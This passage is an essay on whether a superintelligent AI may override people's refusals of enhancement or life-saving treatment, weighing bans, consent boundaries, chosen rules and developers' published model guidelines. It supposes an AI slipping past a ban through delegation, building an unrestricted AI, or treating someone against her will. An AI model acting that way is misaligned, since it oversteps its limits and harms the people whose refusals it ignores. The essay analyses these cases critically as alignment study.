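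An AI banned from overriding refusals has no count of overrides to reduce, but if it cares about Ruth, it still has a motive to look for gaps in the ban. It could pay a clinic to rejuvenate her or build another AI without the ban. In the October 2026 revision of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them not to get around restrictions by delegation or indirect action, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A ban on overrides would need a similar clause.

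### A boundary around each person

A ban on overriding refusals doesn't protect someone who has never been asked. The AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed a different starting point in "Boundaries," a 2022 series of posts on the forum LessWrong. He argued that utility theory lacks a concept of boundaries, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin or a country's border, and needs one. He defined boundaries using the statistical concept of a Markov blanket, a set of variables through which all effects between two parts of a system must pass.

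Let X be Mei's inner state, B everything that is reaching her senses and body, and E the rest of the world. Her boundary is intact against the outside if

I(X_next ; E | X, B) = 0.

Here I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The equation means that once Mei's state and everything reaching her are known, also knowing the rest of the world does not help predict her next state. An AI that could alter her brain without anything passing through her senses or body would break this condition.

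The condition identifies a boundary but not what may cross it. A drug hidden in Ruth's blood-pressure tablets enters through her mouth, just as her breakfast does. Someone has to decide what may enter, presumably the person herself if she is a competent adult. Respecting boundaries therefore still depends on consent, but the default is stronger because the AI needs a person's permission to enter. An AI that only honors refusals may go ahead until she objects.

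This works well for Daniel. He can hear the truth, and the treatment is not allowed to enter his brain until he agrees. It protects Mei less, because she would also hear the arguments of a very persuasive AI, so she still needs safeguards on persuasion.

Ruth's protection depends on whether her boundary is a limit on what the AI may do or a goal it pursues. If the AI may not cross her boundary without permission, it leaves her alone. If its goal is to keep every person's boundary intact, her death is the worst possible failure, because a dead body soon has no boundary left. The AI would then have a reason to rejuvenate her without permission, even though doing so crosses the boundary it is trying to preserve.

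### Rules that people choose

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in a 2020 paper on AI and human values that, because people disagree deeply about morality, designers should look for principles that people with different values could accept as fair, rather than look for the true moral theory and build an AI to follow it. He discussed principles that most cultures already share, such as human rights; principles people would choose without knowing their own place in society; and ways of combining people's views by voting.

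These methods don't all protect Ruth. Human rights would probably support her, since most accounts of them include a right against unwanted medical treatment, but a vote could go against her. Choosing without knowing one's place tends to reproduce the original disagreement. Someone choosing this way might turn out to be Ruth or Oskar, the young man who refuses a cure because he doesn't want to owe his life to a machine. She might permit overrides if she cares most about years of life, or forbid them if she cares most about control over her own body.

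Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI should follow norms suited to its social role and agreed on by the people it affects, rather than try to satisfy preferences. Under this proposal, an AI doctor would stop when a competent patient refused treatment, even if it expected the treatment to make her better off. But nobody has agreed on the role of a superintelligence, and doctors' norms may not carry over to it, because they exist partly to guard against doctors' mistakes.

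A role can still require someone to set aside what she knows. A judge who happens to know that the defendant is guilty must decide the case on the evidence presented in court. People could create a similar role for a superintelligence, one that lets it advise Ruth about her body but not decide for her.

The rule could also differ from person to person. Laukkonen and colleagues want AI to support human flourishing actively, not just avoid harm, but they warn that this can become paternalism when a system has hidden beliefs about how people should live, pushes them toward a narrow set of values and justifies this as benevolence. They think the important question is who decides, so people who don't want such guidance could choose a system that follows their instructions.

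If people chose their own rules, Ruth could choose a ban on overriding her, and Mei could add a delay before any later yes took effect. Daniel could authorize the AI to correct his factual mistakes but not to treat him because of them. Oskar could have asked at 25 to be saved from any refusal that he himself thought lacked a deep reason. These would be actual choices, so Ronald Dworkin's objection that hypothetical contracts bind nobody would not apply.

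The AI still needs a rule for people who haven't chosen one. A ban on overrides is usually the safer default because someone protected by it can authorize them later. It would fail worst for people like Oskar, who never thought about the question before they fell ill.

### Cleaner air and better schools

All these rules depend on knowing when the AI has enhanced someone, which is often unclear. Governments that banned leaded gasoline protected children's intelligence without asking each family. That could be called preventing an injury, but schools raise people's abilities far above what they would otherwise have been, and few people think Mei is entitled to veto her town's schools.

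Suppose the AI releases a harmless vapor that raises the intelligence of everyone in Mei's town by 30 points. She breathes it in as she would breathe cleaner air, but the AI has clearly overridden her refusal. The size of each act's effect can't be what separates the vapor from cleaner air, because the AI could release 60 vapors that each added half a point, and a ban that considered each act separately might allow all of them. The AI therefore has to count the total effect of what it has done to her since she refused.

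A better test is whether the AI could leave Mei out. Cleaning her neighbors' air also cleans hers, but a superintelligence could give the neighbors their 30 points in a tablet. If it can provide a benefit to the people who want it without changing those who have refused, it should. If it can't, the neighbors' claim matters, and their claim to air that doesn't poison them is much stronger than their claim to get smarter without swallowing a tablet. Schools for adults pass because Mei can stay away, and schools for children serve people who need others to decide for them anyway.

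### Losing power without being touched

Mei's refusal could cost her a great deal even if the AI never changed her at all. Suppose she and a publisher can earn 100 together from a book. A standard model of bargaining, due to the mathematician John Nash, gives each side what it could get elsewhere plus half of whatever remains. If Mei could earn 40 elsewhere and the publisher nothing, she gets

40 + (100 - 40) / 2 = 70.

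If enhanced writers then take most of the other work and she could earn only 10 elsewhere, she gets

10 + (100 - 10) / 2 = 55.

This assumes that both sides bargain equally well. An enhanced publisher who could predict the lowest offer she would accept might leave her with little more than 10.

Mei's loss of bargaining power doesn't mean that anyone has overridden her refusal. If every such loss counted as an override, she could stop her neighbors from enhancing themselves, which would give her a right over their minds as well as her own. But the AI may not engineer her losses to get her to agree, as the AI in *Friendship Is Optimal* does. She can also reasonably ask for a decent income and an AI negotiator on her side, which a superintelligence could provide with almost none of its resources. Without them, refusing enhancement would slowly make her poor. She can't reasonably ask to keep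 the same relative position in a society where other people have chosen to change.

### Options that people have no concepts for

A ban on force, deception and manipulation covers the ways of overriding people that humans have thought of. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer has used an analogy with ants to suggest that an AI might have options for which humans lack the concepts. Suppose people promised a colony of ants never to do anything the ants could object to. The ants might object to crushed nests and blocked trails, but they could not object to a plan to sell the field to builders, because they have no concept of selling. The people could sell the field without breaking their promise until construction began.

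Humans are better placed than ants because they can refuse in general terms. Mei can tell the AI to do nothing to her mind without her agreement, which rules out even methods she cannot imagine. The ban should therefore cover enhancing her by any means, and list force, deception and manipulation as examples.

The AI would still have to interpret Mei's words, because it might discover a way of improving her thinking that did not clearly count as doing something to her mind. According to thezvi, OpenAI asks its models in the latest Model Spec to follow both the letter and the spirit of their instructions and to seek clarification when they need it. Following that guidance, the AI would describe the effects Mei could understand, such as that she would think differently and could not go back, and then ask her. If it couldn't describe them even that well, it should not act.

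Wording the ban this broadly could also turn it back into a goal. An AI that aimed to keep Mei unenhanced might hide mathematics books from her or stop a friend from giving her a pill she wanted. The ban should cover only what the AI does to her without her agreement.

### What developers ask of today's assistants

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published instructions about autonomy that show which of the designs the companies have chosen. These instructions govern today's AI assistants, though, not a superintelligence, and their examples mostly involve code, emails and medical questions.

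Claude's constitution, which Askell and colleagues wrote for Anthropic's general-access models, lists autonomy among five things Claude should balance when helping someone. The others are the person's immediate desires, deeper goals, unstated standards and well-being. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude may voice its concerns but should then try to do it the user's way. They also want Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. Balancing autonomy against other considerations resembles penalizing overrides, though Askell and colleagues don't say how much autonomy should count.

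The constitution is much stricter about honesty, which it treats almost as an absolute rule. Claude should basically never deceive anyone, even through true statements or selective emphasis, and should never use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. An AI that followed this rule could not pick the fifty true facts most likely to get a yes from Mei. So the constitution protects the way a person reaches a decision more firmly than it protects the decision itself.

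Askell and colleagues also accept reliance on Claude only when the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn to write it, but someone who wants to improve her skills may not be. Like Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, this test uses a prediction of what a person would think, but mainly to decide when Claude should avoid making people dependent on it. Using the same kind of prediction to justify rejuvenating Ruth would be a much bigger step.

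Askell and colleagues want Claude to be more careful with instructions that unlock unusual behavior than with instructions to be more cautious. An AI that applied the same rule to enhancement would need less proof that a refusal was genuine than that an acceptance was. For now, they also want Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when it is confident that it is right. Ruth needs a limit like this, but this one protects people's ability to oversee AI systems, not each person's authority over her own body. Part of the reasoning for the oversight limit is that stopping is rarely harmful, which is true of most tasks but not of saving an 84-year-old's life.

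OpenAI comes closer to discussing refusals like Ruth's. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the revision of October 29, 2026, which organizes the company's guidance around five values, including human agency. In passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. A model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email and help him think about it, but it should not treat its prediction of what he will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Applied to Ruth, this would rule out treating a prediction that she will agree as her consent.

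OpenAI also considers a user who has told the model not to let him order sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a lava cake, the model should check whether he means to make an exception, and order it if he does. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model should not ask if he orders cupcakes for his child's class. Thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more tightly. One confirming question is enough for a cake, but it would barely protect Mei, who asked the AI to ignore her if it ever talked her into enhancement.

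OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also sets out commitments the company calls red lines, including a promise not to allow its models to be used "for undermining human autonomy". thezvi reports that the 2026 revision left the red lines unchanged. A written promise does not ensure that the models follow it, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec.

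OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains a more basic choice. The company aims to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously, partly because it values human autonomy. An AI that did not itself aim to make Ruth better off would have no motive to override her. It might also do nothing for an 84-year-old who never opened the letter offering rejuvenation, unless someone told it to look for him. If a government told it to rejuvenate everyone, Ruth would still need a rule that made it respect her refusal.
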